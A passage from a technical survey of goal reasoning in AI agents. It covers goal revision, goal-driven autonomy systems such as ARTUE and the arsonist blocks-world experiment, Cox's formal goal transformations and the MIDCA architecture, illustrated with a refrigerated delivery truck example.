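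Grant and colleagues' agent can adopt new intentions, but its tie-breaking rule counts only the old ones it keeps unchanged. Suppose the truck's agent must replace its cold delivery to South. If taking warm crates to South and washing the truck had the same benefit, the rule would rank them equally, because each leaves the same number of old intentions intact. The theory handles specialization better. When an outside order adds a stronger goal, such as cold delivery, the agent removes any weaker goal that the stronger one implies, such as delivery at any temperature.

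A priority list can imitate generalization if the designer writes the weaker goal in advance. If "South's crates arrive by noon, warm or cold" is ranked just above the return to the depot, the agent will choose it at 9:45 and drive on to South after East. The designer has to anticipate and rank each fallback, whereas a hierarchy of predicates can supply weaker versions of many goals.

In *On the Revision of Dynamic Intention Structures*, Ortiz and Hunsberger (2013) noted that much previous work had dealt with when an agent should drop an intention, and they studied how its content could change. Their method splits an intention into separate statements. When a new decision conflicts with some of these, the agent keeps as much as it can, giving priority to the plan's structure, then to the general constraints on the plan's objects, and then to the choices of particular objects.

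In their example, an agent plans to rent a truck and load it, but then decides to rent a particular car. The method removes only the statement that the vehicle is a truck, so the agent now intends to rent and load the car. The agent chose the car, and the method only preserved the rest of the plan. In a second case, the method itself produces a weaker intention. The agent has promised to use a particular hand truck to help someone, then decides to use that hand truck for its own loading. The method removes the specific hand truck from the first intention, so the agent still intends to help with some hand truck. Cox and Veloso would call this abstraction.

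The same ranking could help the delivery truck after its breakdown. Suppose the designer writes South's delivery as "the crates arrive cold at x by noon", "x is a clinic" and "x is South". The last statement names a particular object, so the agent would give it up first and could take the crates to East, where they would arrive cold. This is sensible if the crates hold vaccine. If they hold bandages that South needs, however, the agent would take them to the wrong clinic to keep them cold, because the ranking depends on the form of each statement, not on what the clinic needs.

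## 2007 to 2014: Forming new goals after a surprise

In the logics of goal change, a new goal usually comes from outside the agent, as a request, an order or the output of a planner. Other researchers built agents that create new goals themselves when something unexpected happens. Researchers have studied goal formation, which Cox's list calls insertion, more than any other operation on goals.

### Explaining a scream

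*Perpetual Self-Aware Cognitive Agents* (Cox, 2007) joins the Prodigy planner to Meta-AQUA, a program that understands stories by explaining why characters act as they do. The combined agent, INTRO, can generate its own goals. An earlier paper with the same title (Cox, 2005) shows how this works in the Wumpus World, a textbook grid in which an agent looks for gold and avoids a monster, the wumpus. In Cox's version, the world is a corridor of four cells, and the wumpus is harmless but screams when hungry.

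Meta-AQUA skims over ordinary movements but treats loud noises as interesting. When the wumpus screams, Meta-AQUA searches its memory for an explanation and finds a rule that hunger causes screaming. When reading a story, it would use an explanation to improve its own knowledge. INTRO instead forms the goal of removing the cause, the wumpus's hunger. Prodigy finds a plan that includes feeding the wumpus, and the screaming stops.

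A surprise can mean that something is wrong with the world or that the agent's expectations were wrong. Cox programmed INTRO to always assume the first and left choosing between them for later work. The choice matters outside the Wumpus World. If the truck's agent expects the load to stay below 2°C when 8°C is normal, it should correct its expectation instead of asking for a stronger refrigerator.

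### The cycle of goal-driven autonomy

*Goal-Driven Autonomy in a Navy Strategy Simulation* (Molineaux, Klenk and Aha, 2010) presented a general framework for such agents. The planner produces a plan ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ and expectations ⟨χ₁, …, χₙ⟩, where χᵢ describes the states that should result from action aᵢ. As Aha explains in *Goal Reasoning: Foundations, Emerging Applications, and Prospects* (2018), the agent compares what it observes with χᵢ after each action. If they differ, it looks for an explanation, forms a goal in response, and decides which of its goals to pursue next.

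Cox gives an everyday example in Aha and colleagues' 2013 collection *Goal Reasoning*. A normally calm baby starts crying in public. The mother knows that hunger and a dirty diaper both cause crying, so she checks the diaper, finds it clean and concludes that the baby is hungry. Her new goal is that the baby not be hungry, and her plan is to get a bottle and feed the baby.

The last step is deciding what to do with the old goal. Suppose the truck's agent traces the failed refrigeration to a filter that nobody at the depot has cleaned. It could form the goal that the depot clean its filters every month. That goal would not help today's crates, so the agent can leave it on the agenda and go on to East. If the cause were a fire in the engine, the agent would have to put the deliveries on hold. An agent that forms a new goal must therefore also select which goal to pursue, a problem that later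 tests with underwater surveys examined.

Not every discrepancy threatens the agent's goals, and when one does, it may have several causes that the agent could remove. Cox imagines a logistics company whose planes stand unloaded because the airport workers are on strike over low pay and bad conditions. The company could raise wages, improve conditions, bring in strike-breakers or try to persuade the workers that conditions are fine. Cox argues that it should ask why the workers chose to stop now. They had worked for the same wages before, which suggests that the conditions led to the strike.

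Cox doesn't want the agent to choose among these goals by how much effort each would take, because estimating that would require planning before it had a goal. But an agent that ignores effort may set out to remove a cause it can't remove. Asking a better question narrows the choice only if the agent knows enough history to answer it.

The basic cycle also has no process for suspending a goal or revising one whose plan can't be carried out. Aha's group responded in 2014 with a more detailed model, the Goal Lifecycle, in which a goal passes through stages such as selection, planning and execution. If something goes wrong, the agent can repair the plan, defer the goal or send it back to an earlier stage.

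### ARTUE

Molineaux and colleagues built the framework into an agent called ARTUE (Autonomous Response to Unexpected Events) and tested it in a Navy training simulation. *Goal-driven Autonomy Without GDA* (McKenney and Ruml, 2023) describes the three scenarios. In the first, ARTUE's ship is identifying nearby vessels when a submarine attacks, and ARTUE adds the goal of finding and destroying the submarine. In the second, the ship is carrying cargo when a severe storm arises, and ARTUE adds the goals of seeking shelter and rescuing people from a sinking ship. In the third, ARTUE hunts a submarine and sweeps the mines the submarine lays.

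ARTUE generates explanations by reasoning about what it can't see, but it forms new goals from principles that its designers wrote for each domain. The designers also gave each kind of goal a fixed intensity, which determines its priority. For example, ARTUE can infer that a submarine is probably nearby, but its designers decided in advance that a hostile submarine is a reason to attack.

*Goal-Driven Autonomy for Responding to Unexpected Events in Strategy Simulations* (Klenk, Molineaux and Aha, 2012; printed in a journal in 2013) extended the tests to three scenarios in a strategy game, Battle of Survival. The agent with a goal reasoner beat one that planned once and one that replanned only for its original goal. Paredes and Ruml later rebuilt the scenarios as Harvester World.

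These baselines are weak. In the first Navy scenario, the score rewarded the agent for destroying the submarine, but an agent that kept replanning for the goal "identify nearby ships" had no reason to attack it. The comparison shows that agents benefit from being able to adopt a goal that the score rewards, but not that explaining a surprise is the best way to find such a goal.

Molineaux and colleagues also reported that each of ARTUE's components contributed to its performance. This result shows that ARTUE needs its goal reasoner, but a differently designed agent might not. McKenney and Ruml make this point in reply by comparing ARTUE to an engine that stops working if someone removes its carburettor, even though fuel injection might do the job better.

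### Putting out fires or catching the arsonist

In *Goal-Driven Autonomy for Cognitive Systems*, Paisner, Cox and colleagues (2014) compared two kinds of new goal, one that deals with a symptom and one that deals with its cause. They used an early version of MIDCA in a blocks world where the agent builds houses by stacking square blocks and putting a triangular roof on top. At each of 1,000 steps, a hidden arsonist had a 40% chance of setting a block on fire, unless the agent had already caught him. The agent could see every fire but not who lit it. It scored one point for each block that wasn't burning when its tower was finished.

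The first agent followed a fixed list of building goals. The second used a decision tree, trained on examples that people had labelled, to generate the goal of putting out a fire whenever a block was burning. Fire goals had priority, so the agent paused building to pursue them. The third agent also had an explanation program built on Meta-AQUA. The program's memory contained a pattern in which a criminal lights an object and the object burns. Removing either the criminal or the means of ignition would prevent the fire. The program selected the criminal, so the agent formed the goal of arresting him.

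| Goals beyond building | Towers finished | Score |
|---|---|---|
| None | most | about 238 |
| Put out each fire | fewer | 367 |
| Put out fires and arrest the arsonist | nearly as many as the first agent | 584 |

Paisner and colleagues give the first agent's score only indirectly, by reporting that 367 was 54.2% better. They also write that 584 was 245.4% better, which appears to be a slip. A score of 584 is 245.4% of the first agent's score, an improvement of about 145%.

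The time spent on fires accounts for most of the gap between the second and third agents. An arsonist who stays free lights about 400 fires in 1,000 steps. If the second agent spends one step on each fire, it has about 600 steps, or 60% of its time, left for building. Its score was 63% of the third agent's.

If an arrest takes k steps and then saves 0.4 steps of firefighting at every later step, the same arithmetic shows that the agent recovers those k steps after k/0.4 = 2.5k later steps. An agent with only one more tower to build might therefore do better to put out the fires without pursuing the arsonist.

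Only the third agent knew about arsonists, so the experiment doesn't separate the value of forming a goal from the value of that knowledge. The agent's explanation was also correct because the researchers had put an arsonist in the world. Paisner and colleagues mention that poor safety conditions could also cause fires, in which case the third agent would have spent time looking for someone who didn't exist. They consider the example too simple to generalize from easily.

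Still, the second and third agents show two ways of producing a new goal. The decision tree links states directly to goals, and people have to train a new tree when the world changes, even slightly. Aha notes that if designers could supply the right goal for every situation in advance, goal reasoning would just be looking up the answer. An explanation can apply to situations that nobody listed, as long as their causes are familiar.

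### What justifies a new goal

When the truck's planner relaxes "twelve crates cold" to "eight cold, four warm", the new goal still serves part of the clinics' request. But the goal of arresting an arsonist is unrelated to the goal of putting block D on block C, and is neither a broader nor a narrower version of it. The arrest goal needs a different justification, because Cox's rule of changing a goal as little as possible gives no guidance when there is no old goal to stay close to.

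In ARTUE's storm, a norm justifies the new goal. The designers decided that a ship should rescue sailors, even though this does nothing for the cargo. The construction agent's new goal is justified by its standing mission to build houses, since arson threatens the houses it will build later as well as the current one. An agent's own motives can also justify a new goal. *Toward Self-Motivated, Cognitive, Continually Planning Agents* (Liu and Schubert, 2015) describes agents that plan continuously to maximize long-term reward, so a goal is worth adopting if pursuing it is likely to increase that reward.

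In *The Problem with Problems*, Cox (2020) tries to give a more general answer. He defines a problem as a situation that limits an agent's choice of goals or actions, and argues that an agent should store an explanation of the limit with the new goal. For example, a half-built house's missing roof becomes a problem once the owner's belongings are inside, because rain could ruin them. This explanation justifies the goal of adding a roof. The definition also covers limits on goals the agent doesn't yet have. Abandoned cars in the street are a problem for a homeowner even if she has no plans to sell, because they lower the house's value.

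This definition is very broad, because almost everything an agent does rules out some option. If the truck drives to East, for example, it can no longer reach South by 10:30. The agent still needs values, a mission or a norm to know which lost options matter.

### Are formed goals only hidden subgoals?

McKenney and Ruml argue that an agent needs only one goal, to minimize cost. If designers assign a cost to each bad event, a good planner will act as if it were forming and switching goals. On this view, catching the arsonist is a subgoal of an unstated aim.

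They tested this with a simulated Navy ship that protects four cargo ships from one to three hidden submarines on a seven-by-seven grid. The penalties were 1 point for each move, 20 for a hit on a cargo ship and 80 for the loss of one. The Navy ship used hindsight optimization, the method from Harvester World, to generate possible positions for the submarines and plan for each possibility. In 200 random worlds, its average total penalty was lower than that of every other agent except one that could see all the submarines. It also patrolled without having been given a goal to do so.

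Another agent imagined submarines in the same way but never learned from what it saw. It still did much better than ships that followed a fixed patrol or moved to protect a cargo ship after an attack. Anticipating trouble therefore helped even without reacting to surprises, whereas the goal-driven autonomy cycle starts only after a surprise. But the experiment doesn't show that planning does as well as ARTUE, because ARTUE wasn't tested and the patrolling and reacting ships resembled the agents it had already beaten.

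The arsonist experiment suggests a reply to the objection. Planners create subgoals for unmet preconditions, but stacking blocks required neither putting out fires nor making an arrest, since the first agent finished more towers than any other while its blocks burned. If the goal were a tower without burning blocks, putting out fires would become a subgoal, but the agent could still finish any given tower without catching the arsonist. The arrest helps only the total score over many towers. The researchers wanted a high total score, but they gave the agents only building goals and ways of generating other goals.

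The objection is right that the arrest is worthwhile only if it serves a further aim, but ordinary subgoaling from the agent's building goals would not have produced it. If the designers had given a planner the scoring rule and the information that arsonists might exist, it could have found the arrest by comparing plans. McKenney and Ruml's ship had similar information, including the maximum number of submarines and roughly how they chose their targets. Both approaches require someone to describe the hidden cause in advance.

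If the agent stores the explanation, as Cox recommends, a user who asks why building has stopped can learn that the agent is looking for an arsonist. The user can then tell it that the fires come from faulty wiring. The agent no longer has a reason to seek an arrest and can drop that goal, as Cohen and Levesque's agent drops a relativized goal.

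## 2016 to 2017: Formal definitions of the operations

*Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* (Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta, 2017) uses one notation for very different operations on goals, such as an agent deciding to arrest an arsonist and a planner letting South's crates arrive warm. Cox had begun publishing this notation in 2016. It starts from classical planning, which has states S, actions A, a function γ that gives the state after an action, and a goal formula. It then adds functions that operate on the goal.

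### Transformations as functions

A goal transformation δ takes a goal from the set G of possible goals and returns a goal from the same set. It has four parts, much like an action in a planner:

δ = (head(δ), parameter(δ), pre(δ), res(δ))

The head is the operation's name, the parameter is the goal it receives, pre(δ) is a set of preconditions, and res(δ) is the goal it returns. The set of transformations an agent may select is

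Δ = {δ | δ : G → G}

Taken literally, the definition of Δ includes every function from goals to goals. Four possible goals would give 4⁴ = 256 functions, including one that maps every goal to washing the truck. In practice, a programmer supplies a short list, such as generalization, specialization and identity.

The identity transformation is the tuple (identity, g, {true}, g), so its precondition always holds and it returns the goal unchanged. Insertion, δ*() = g, takes no input and creates a goal. A function without input would return the same goal every time, so this notation only marks where a new goal enters. The definition does not cover how the agent arrives at that goal, for instance by explaining a scream.

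Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta list six operations (formulation, selection, change, monitoring, delegation and achievement) and claim that each is a kind of transformation. They show this for formulation and change, but extending it to the other four would be hard without changing the type of δ.

Selection has to compare the goals on the agenda, but δ takes only one goal as input. Delegation can transfer a goal to another agent without changing its formula, and achievement changes the world rather than the goal.

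### Interpreting, then replanning

The interpretation function β takes the current state and goal and returns a goal, which may be new:

β : S × G → G

If the agent selects the operations δ₁, δ₂, …, δₙ, β returns g′ = δₙ(… δ₂(δ₁(g))). In his 2020 restatement, Cox writes goal formulation as β(s, ∅) → g and goal change as β(s, g) → g′, where ∅ means the agent has no goal yet.

A changed goal may need a different plan. The planning function φ takes the state, the new goal and what is left of the old plan, and returns a plan for the new goal:

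φ(s, g′, π) → π′

Suppose the agent has formed a goal g₀ and a plan π₀ that begins with action α₁. One pass through the loop is then

s₁ = γ(s₀, α₁)

g₁ = β(s₁, g₀)

π₁ = φ(s₁, g₁, π₀ without α₁)

Here the state, the plan and the goal can all change, whereas Brenner and Nebel's loop changed only the state and the plan on each pass. If β returns the old goal, φ covers ordinary plan repair and replanning.

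Every state in the loop comes from γ, which predicts only the results of the agent's own actions, so γ would still predict working refrigeration in the truck after the breakdown. For β to respond to the breakdown, s₁ has to be the state the agent observes. Cox's 2020 version lists the observed and expected states separately, so an agent can compare them.

### Generalization and its inverse

Generalization is one of two operations that Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta write out in full. It applies to a goal g = p(obj₁, obj₂), a single predicate that relates two objects. CL is a hierarchy of predicates, and ⊤ is a placeholder above its root. The preconditions and the result are:

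- pre₁: p ∈ CL, obj₁ ∈ Objs and obj₂ ∈ Objs
- pre₂: there is a p′ ∈ CL such that superclass(p) = p′ and p′ ≠ ⊤
- pre₃: limitedResourcesForGoal(s, g)
- result: p′(obj₁, obj₂)

Their example is the goal stableOn(A,B), which means that block A sits on block B with mortar between them. Its parent predicate is on, which doesn't require mortar. If another agent has used up the mortar, all three preconditions hold and the goal becomes on(A,B).

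A second generalization would fail if *on* is the root of the hierarchy, because its parent is then ⊤. This limit, which retraction does not have, is useful. If ⊤ were a predicate, it would be true of any two objects, and an agent could satisfy the goal by doing nothing.

The third precondition, limitedResourcesForGoal, mostly determines whether the operation applies, but the definition gives only its name. For the truck, it would have to compare the remaining cooling time with the time needed for two cold deliveries. In a larger domain, this test could be as hard as deciding whether a plan exists.

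Specialization has the same first precondition, and the other parts mirror those of generalization. L_C is the set of leaves, the predicates with nothing below them:

- pre₂: there is a p′ ∈ CL such that superclass(p′) = p and p′ ∉ L_C
- pre₃: surplusResourcesForGoal(s, g)
- result: p′(obj₁, obj₂)

The leaf condition appears to be a mistake, because it requires that the new, narrower predicate not be a leaf. If the hierarchy contains only on and stableOn, then stableOn is a leaf, so an agent that has relaxed its goal to on(A,B) can never restore the original, even if mortar becomes available. Likewise, the truck's agent couldn't go back from delivered to deliveredCold. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta explain that the precondition is meant to ensure that a child predicate exists, which p ∉ L_C would do.

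Even with this correction, specialization is only a partial inverse. Each predicate has one parent but may have several children. If delivered is the parent of both deliveredCold and deliveredUnopened, an agent that moves up from the first and down again could end at the second. It needs a record of where it started, and Cox added one in 2020. His "goal trajectory" is a sequence of state-goal pairs that runs from the original goal to the current one:

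⟨(s₀, g₁), (sᵢ, β(sᵢ, g₁)), …, (sⱼ, g_c)⟩

### How the agent selects operations

Two algorithms connect these definitions. The first, called choose, takes the state, the current goal and the ordered set Δ:

1. If Δ is empty, return an empty sequence.
2. Otherwise, look at the first operation in Δ. If all its preconditions hold, add it to the sequence.
3. Remove that operation from Δ, whether or not it qualified, and repeat with the rest.

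The second algorithm, β, calls choose, reverses the resulting sequence, and then updates the agenda. In the table, g is the current goal and g′ is the result of applying every selected operation except insertion.

| Operations selected | Change to the agenda | Goal returned |
|---|---|---|
| Insertion only | adds δ*() | g ∧ δ*() |
| Insertion and others | replaces g with g′ and adds δ*() | g′ ∧ δ*() |
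| No insertion | replaces g with g′ | g′ |

When the goal is stableOn(A,B) and there is no mortar, `choose` selects generalization. It also selects identity, because identity's precondition is always true, but it does not select specialization, because there is no surplus. β then applies both selected operations, returns on(A,B), and replaces the old goal on the agenda with it.

Since choose accepts identity whenever it is on the list, selecting identity when another operation also qualifies does not mean that the agent has decided to keep its goal. In the first two rows, β also joins the new goal to the current one, which commits the agent to the new goal at once. If the truck's engine catches fire, β returns the goal of putting out the fire and delivering the crates by noon, and there may be no plan that achieves both. Cox's 2020 version allows the current goal to be one, some or all of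 the goals on the agenda, so a separate selection step could set the deliveries aside.

Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta say that choose inverts the order of Δ and that reversing the sequence restores it. This is puzzling because choose attaches each operation to the front of the remaining sequence with the same bar notation they use for plans, where it keeps the original order. On that reading, the reversal makes β apply the last operation first. This makes no difference when one of two operations is identity, but it can when an agent both generalizes and specializes. Generalizing a predicate and then specializing it may not lead back to the starting predicate, as the opposite order does.

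### Checking every precondition against the old goal

More seriously, choose never calculates an intermediate goal. Its recursive call passes on only the remaining operations, and β applies operations after choose has finished. The agent therefore checks every precondition against the goal it started with and can use each operation at most once per call.

This can make it give up more of the goal than necessary. Suppose the truck's programmer also defines abstraction, with the same test for limited resources as generalization. After the breakdown, both operations qualify for each of South's four crates. Generalization alone would make the goal achievable, but choose has already selected abstraction as well, so the crates may now arrive warm and at any clinic. The number of goal states rises to 136 × 6⁴ = 176,256, compared with 2,176 after generalization alone.

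It can also rule out useful sequences. Concretion can't follow abstraction within one call, because choose checks concretion while the goal still names South. If a goal has to move up two levels, from deliveredFrozen to deliveredCold to delivered, one call moves it only to deliveredCold. The agent has to call β again, perhaps after the planner has failed a second time.

Using each operation only once guarantees that `choose` stops, because an agent that could reuse operations might alternate between generalizing and specializing forever. A small fix would be to apply each accepted operation immediately and check the next one against the result. In the example above, abstraction would then fail its resource test, because cooling is no longer a missing resource once the truck may deliver warm crates. The agent would still need two calls to move up two levels.

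Despite its name, *choose* also takes every operation that qualifies rather than comparing them. The rules that Kondrakunta and colleagues published in 2022 instead select one operation when several are possible.

### Goals with more than one statement

Most goals in planning are conjunctions, but the formal definition of generalization covers only one statement about two objects. It doesn't apply to working(refrigerationUnit), which has one object. Extending the definition is easy if the parent predicate takes the same objects as the child. If the parent takes fewer, as when deliveredBy(c₉, South, driver) becomes delivered(c₉, South), the programmer must specify which object to drop. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta present their definition as one specific transformation, so this limit isn't a flaw in the general idea.

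Conjunctions are harder because their statements compete for resources. In the 2017 paper's own example, an agent has one piece of mortar and needs three:

{stableOn(A,D), stableOn(C,A), stableOn(B,C)}

The agent changes this goal to {on(A,D), on(C,A), stableOn(B,C)}, which uses its one piece of mortar. The formal definition doesn't explain this result. If the agent tests each statement separately, one piece is enough every time, so it relaxes nothing and the planner fails again. If it tests the whole goal, there isn't enough mortar, so it relaxes all three statements and leaves the mortar unused. The test gives the published result only if it counts the mortar already reserved for other statements. The definition also gives no reason to put the mortar under B rather than under A.

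Cardona-Rivera, Gardone and colleagues, in *Re-examining the Planning Basis of Goal-driven Autonomy Problems*, propose a notation that handles sets of statements directly. They describe a change of goal by a "refinement" r with three lists, just as STRIPS describes an action:

β(g, r, s) = (g \ DEL(r)) ∪ ADD(r), if the statements in PRE(r) hold in the goal or the state; otherwise g

Relaxing one joint of the tower means deleting stableOn(A,D) from the goal and adding on(A,D), with the other two statements unchanged. PRE(r) can include conditions on both the goal and the state, so it can include the shortage of mortar. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues also suggest a general trigger for reasoning about goals, the failure of a condition the agent is supposed to maintain. For the truck, that condition could be working refrigeration. They leave the algorithm for selecting refinements to later work.

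### Does the narrower predicate imply the broader one?

Generalization relaxes a goal only if every state that satisfies the child predicate also satisfies the parent, but the definition requires only that the hierarchy links the two.

A planner may not treat a block that is stably on another as being on it. A classical state is a set of statements, and the planner checks whether the goal statements are in the set. The 2017 paper describes stacking with mortar as the action that achieves stableOn(A,B) and stacking without mortar as the one that achieves on(A,B). If those were the only relevant effects, a tower with mortar would not satisfy the goal on(A,B). If an agent had already mortared A onto D when the rest of the mortar disappeared, and then relaxed all three statements, its planner would find on(A,D) missing and might take A off again to stack it without mortar.

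To prevent this, the programmer can make the mortar action add both statements and make any action that removes on(A,B) also remove stableOn(A,B). If stableOn(A,B) implies on(A,B) in the initial state and every action preserves this implication, it holds in every state the agent can reach. A separate rule that derives on(A,B) from stableOn(A,B) would have the same effect.

Replacing a predicate with its parent in the hierarchy relaxes a statement, but has the opposite effect when the statement is negated. Cox, Dannenhauer and Kondrakunta allow goals to contain negated statements, such as ¬stableOn(A,B) for a block that someone will need to move later. Replacing stableOn with its parent gives ¬on(A,B), which is stricter because it forbids A to rest on B at all. To relax a negated statement, an agent has to move down the hierarchy. Their generalization operation avoids this mistake because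 its parameter is a statement without negation.

### The missing measure of similarity

*Goal Operations for Cognitive Systems* defines goal change as changing a goal to "a similar one", and the slides for *The Rational Selection of Goal Operations* (2021) repeat this wording. In a workshop paper from the same year, Kondrakunta and colleagues instead say that the objective stays the same while the approach may differ. Their 2022 definition requires the difference between the two goals to be minimal.

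These definitions give different results for the tower when one piece of mortar remains. Relaxing all three joints would count under the 2017 definition because the new goal is similar to the original. It wouldn't count under the 2022 definition, because relaxing only two joints is a smaller change. Under the workshop definition, it counts if the objective was to have a tower and mortar was only a way of building it. But then the agent could have made "a tower" its goal from the start, and leaving out the mortar would have been a change of plan rather than a change of goal.

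The formal definitions include none of these conditions. A single generalization moves only one step up the hierarchy, which keeps the change small in one sense, but neither choose nor β compares the old goal with the new one. Cardona-Rivera and colleagues write goal change as the refinement ⟨g, g′, g⟩, with no restriction on g′.

One possible measure is the number of states that satisfy both goals divided by the number that satisfy at least one. Unlike the raw counts, this ratio stays the same if the planner also records whether the truck's radio is on. Another starting point is van Riemsdijk and Yorke-Smith's work on partly achieved goals, which uses metric functions to represent an agent's progress toward a single goal. An agent could also use such a metric to estimate how much of its original goal it would achieve by pursuing a new one. The table applies both ideas to the truck at 9:45,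 without ice.

| New goal | Goal states shared with the original | Crates at their own clinic | Crates delivered cold to any clinic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline of 13:00 | 81% | no plan | no plan |
| South's crates may arrive warm | 6% | 12 | 8 |
| No requirement on South's crates | 0.01% | 8 | 8 |
| South's crates go to East | 0% | 8 | 12 |

If similarity is measured by shared goal states, the most similar goal is the one with the later deadline, which doesn't help because the truck still can't achieve it. The measure also depends on how finely the planner describes the world. If the planner recorded ten temperature levels, only one of them cold, the share for warm delivery would drop from 6% to 0.01%.

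Both progress metrics are based only on what the truck can achieve, but they lead to different choices between letting South's crates arrive warm and sending them to East, so a programmer would still have to choose a metric for each load.

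## 2016 to 2022: Goal operations in the MIDCA architecture and their tests

The formal definitions specify how each operation changes a goal, but not which part of a running agent should perform it or when. Cox's group worked on both questions in MIDCA, the Metacognitive Integrated Dual-Cycle Architecture. An early version of MIDCA ran the arsonist test. A cognitive architecture supplies the parts that many agents need, such as perception, memory and planning, and researchers add knowledge of a particular domain. Cox presented the architecture in the 2016 paper *MIDCA* as a way to study autonomy and reasoning about goals.

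### The two cycles

MIDCA's cognitive cycle has six phases. *MIDCA, Version 1.4*, the system's user manual by Dannenhauer, Brown and colleagues, explains them with a chicken named Clucky that has to cross a road. Clucky starts on the right, and Perceive copies this state of the world into memory. Interpret looks for anything unexpected and can create goals, but in this example it only asks the user for one, and the user enters onleft(clucky). Evaluate removes goals the agent has achieved, and so far there are none. Intend commits to a goal from the agenda, Plan finds a one-step plan, and Act carries it out. On the next pass, Evaluate finds Clucky on the left and removes the goal.

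The metacognitive cycle has the same structure, but it observes and changes the cognitive cycle instead of the world. Its Monitor phase reads a trace, a record of what each part of the cognitive cycle received and produced. If something has gone wrong, the next phases set a goal for the agent's own reasoning and plan how to achieve it. The last phase, Control, carries out that plan. In version 1.4, Control can add a module, remove one or transform a goal. An agent whose planner fails could therefore switch to another planner or goal.

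The manual assigns operations on goals to these phases:

| Operation | What the agent does | Phase in version 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Formation | creates a goal after a surprise | Interpret |
| Monitoring | checks that a goal is still useful | Interpret |
| Abandonment | removes a goal from consideration | Interpret |
| Achievement | verifies that a goal is satisfied | Evaluate |
| Selection | commits to a goal from the agenda | Intend |
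| Change | replaces a goal with a similar one | Control (metacognitive cycle) |
| Suspension and resumption | pauses a goal and returns to it | unclear |
| Delegation | finds another agent to pursue a goal | none |
| Interpretation | infers what another agent's request means | none |

It is unclear whether MIDCA can suspend and resume goals, because the manual's text describes it doing both, while its table lists them as not implemented. Either way, goals can wait, because MIDCA keeps them in a graph ordered by precedence and Intend takes only those with nothing ahead of them. In the blocks world, a short function written by the programmer ranks putting out fires above stacking. If the programmer swapped two of the numbers in it, the agent would put stacking first, even when blocks were on fire.

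Goal monitoring checks whether the reason for a goal still holds, not how much progress the agent has made towards it. If MIDCA controlled the service robot with the coffee order, Interpret could check on every pass whether the customer was still in the building. Cohen and Levesque's relativized goals require the same check, but their logic doesn't include a step at which the agent makes it. Kondrakunta and colleagues define goal monitoring as tracking whether a goal is still relevant or necessary. They left it out of their experiments on choosing between operations.

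### Changing the goal inside or outside the planner

MIDCA mainly uses HTN planners, which use a library of methods to break down tasks. A programmer can build a goal change into this library by writing two methods for joining blocks, one that uses mortar if any is available and one that uses none. If the mortar runs out, the planner then finds a plan for a weaker tower on its first attempt. But the programmer has to anticipate each shortage, add a check to every method it affects, and repeat the work for a different kind of planner.

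The agenda may also stop matching the plan. Unless the method also updates the agenda, it will still contain the goal of a fully mortared tower, which a plain tower doesn't satisfy. Evaluate won't remove that goal, and the agent will keep trying to achieve it. The goal states haven't changed in this case, and the planner has returned a plan that doesn't reach any of them.

The metacognitive cycle can instead change the goal after the planner fails. This works with any planner, since the cycle only has to detect that the planner returned no plan. The agent also represents the change explicitly in memory, as an action on a goal, so it can reason about whether to make the change.

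The main drawback is the extra computation. The planner must fail, or at least issue a warning, before the metacognitive cycle responds, and then the agent has to plan again. Monitoring also takes time. Version 1.4 runs a complete metacognitive cycle after every module of the cognitive cycle. A sample agent in the manual has eight modules, so it would run eight metacognitive cycles on each pass even if nothing went wrong. Cox, Mohammad and colleagues (2021), in *Computational Metacognition*, acknowledge that an agent under severe time pressure may do better to use that time for planning or acting. The truck faces this pressure at 9:45 if North has ice, because any delay in packing it makes the last delivery late.

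An agent could avoid some failed searches by predicting them. In what Cox and colleagues call anticipatory metacognition, the agent suspends a goal when its resources seem insufficient to achieve it. Suspending the goal prompts the agent to look for someone to delegate it to before the planner has tried and failed.

### Three joints and one piece of mortar

MIDCA's developers illustrated goal change with the four-block tower from the 2017 paper. The tower needs three pieces of mortar, but the agent has only one.

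Intend commits to the three goal statements, and Plan searches for a way to achieve them and finds none. The metacognitive cycle then compares the trace with what should have happened. Cox and colleagues write this expectation as a triple:

(g ∈ sᵢ, Plan, π ∈ sᵢ₊₁)

Here sᵢ and sᵢ₊₁ are the contents of the agent's memory before and after planning. If memory held a goal g before planning, it should hold a plan π afterwards. Since it doesn't, the metacognitive cycle adopts the goal of making the agent's current goal achievable. Its plan has one action, transform-goal, which Control carries out by generalizing two of the three statements. On the next pass, Intend selects the new goal, and Plan finds a way to build the tower with two plain joints and one mortared joint.

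A planner may fail to find a plan because there is too little mortar or because its library lacks a method, and the failure looks the same in both cases. If a method is missing, the right response is to repair the library or use another planner. In this example, the developers knew that mortar was the problem and had supplied a transformation to deal with it.

They then tested the agent by scoring its finished towers, with one point for each block and one for each mortared joint. A four-block tower is therefore worth at most 4 + 3 = 7 points. The table shows how these rules apply to one such tower.

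| Pieces of mortar | With goal change | With a fixed goal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 0 |
| 1 | 5 | 0 |
| 2 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 | 7 | 7 |

More generally, a tower of n blocks has n − 1 joints and is worth at most 2n − 1 points. With m pieces of mortar, too few for every joint, the agent that changes its goal earns n + m points if it finishes the tower. This is more than half the maximum even when m is zero.

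The developers collected data from 260 runs with different amounts of mortar and numbers of goals. Goal change helped only when mortar was scarce. In part of that range, the fixed-goal agent's score fell to zero. With mortar held at five pieces, the fixed-goal agent also lost more as the number of goals grew.

The advantage is this large mainly because the fixed-goal agent gets no points for an unmet goal. If it could use its one piece of mortar to join two blocks and collect points for the unfinished tower, it would earn three points, and changing the goal would gain two points instead of five.

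MIDCA can be less strict than the fixed-goal agent in these runs. In an example run in the manual, the agent has begun a plan to put C on B when the user adds the goal of putting A on C. The planner finds no plan for both goals, so Act continues with the existing plan, which achieves one of them. This fallback needs an earlier plan, which the mortar agent didn't have. Still, the example shows that an agent can keep its goals unchanged and achieve some of them, an alternative that the 260 runs didn't test.

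### When the agent's knowledge is at fault

Sometimes a failure comes from the agent's knowledge rather than its plan or goal. Cox's earlier agent INTRO always assumed that a surprise meant something was wrong with the world. In their 2021 paper, Cox and colleagues described a version of MIDCA that can find fault with its own knowledge. This version was also their first complete implementation of the metacognitive cycle. Earlier publications had covered only parts of the cycle and made large assumptions about the rest.

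Their example is a gardening agent that must kill invasive plants with herbicide and preserve native ones. It doesn't know that spraying one cell also kills the plants in neighbouring cells. When it sprays an invasive plant, the native plant next to it dies, and Interpret can't explain why. If another gardener had been spraying nearby, Interpret could have attributed the death to that person and formed the goal of stopping them.

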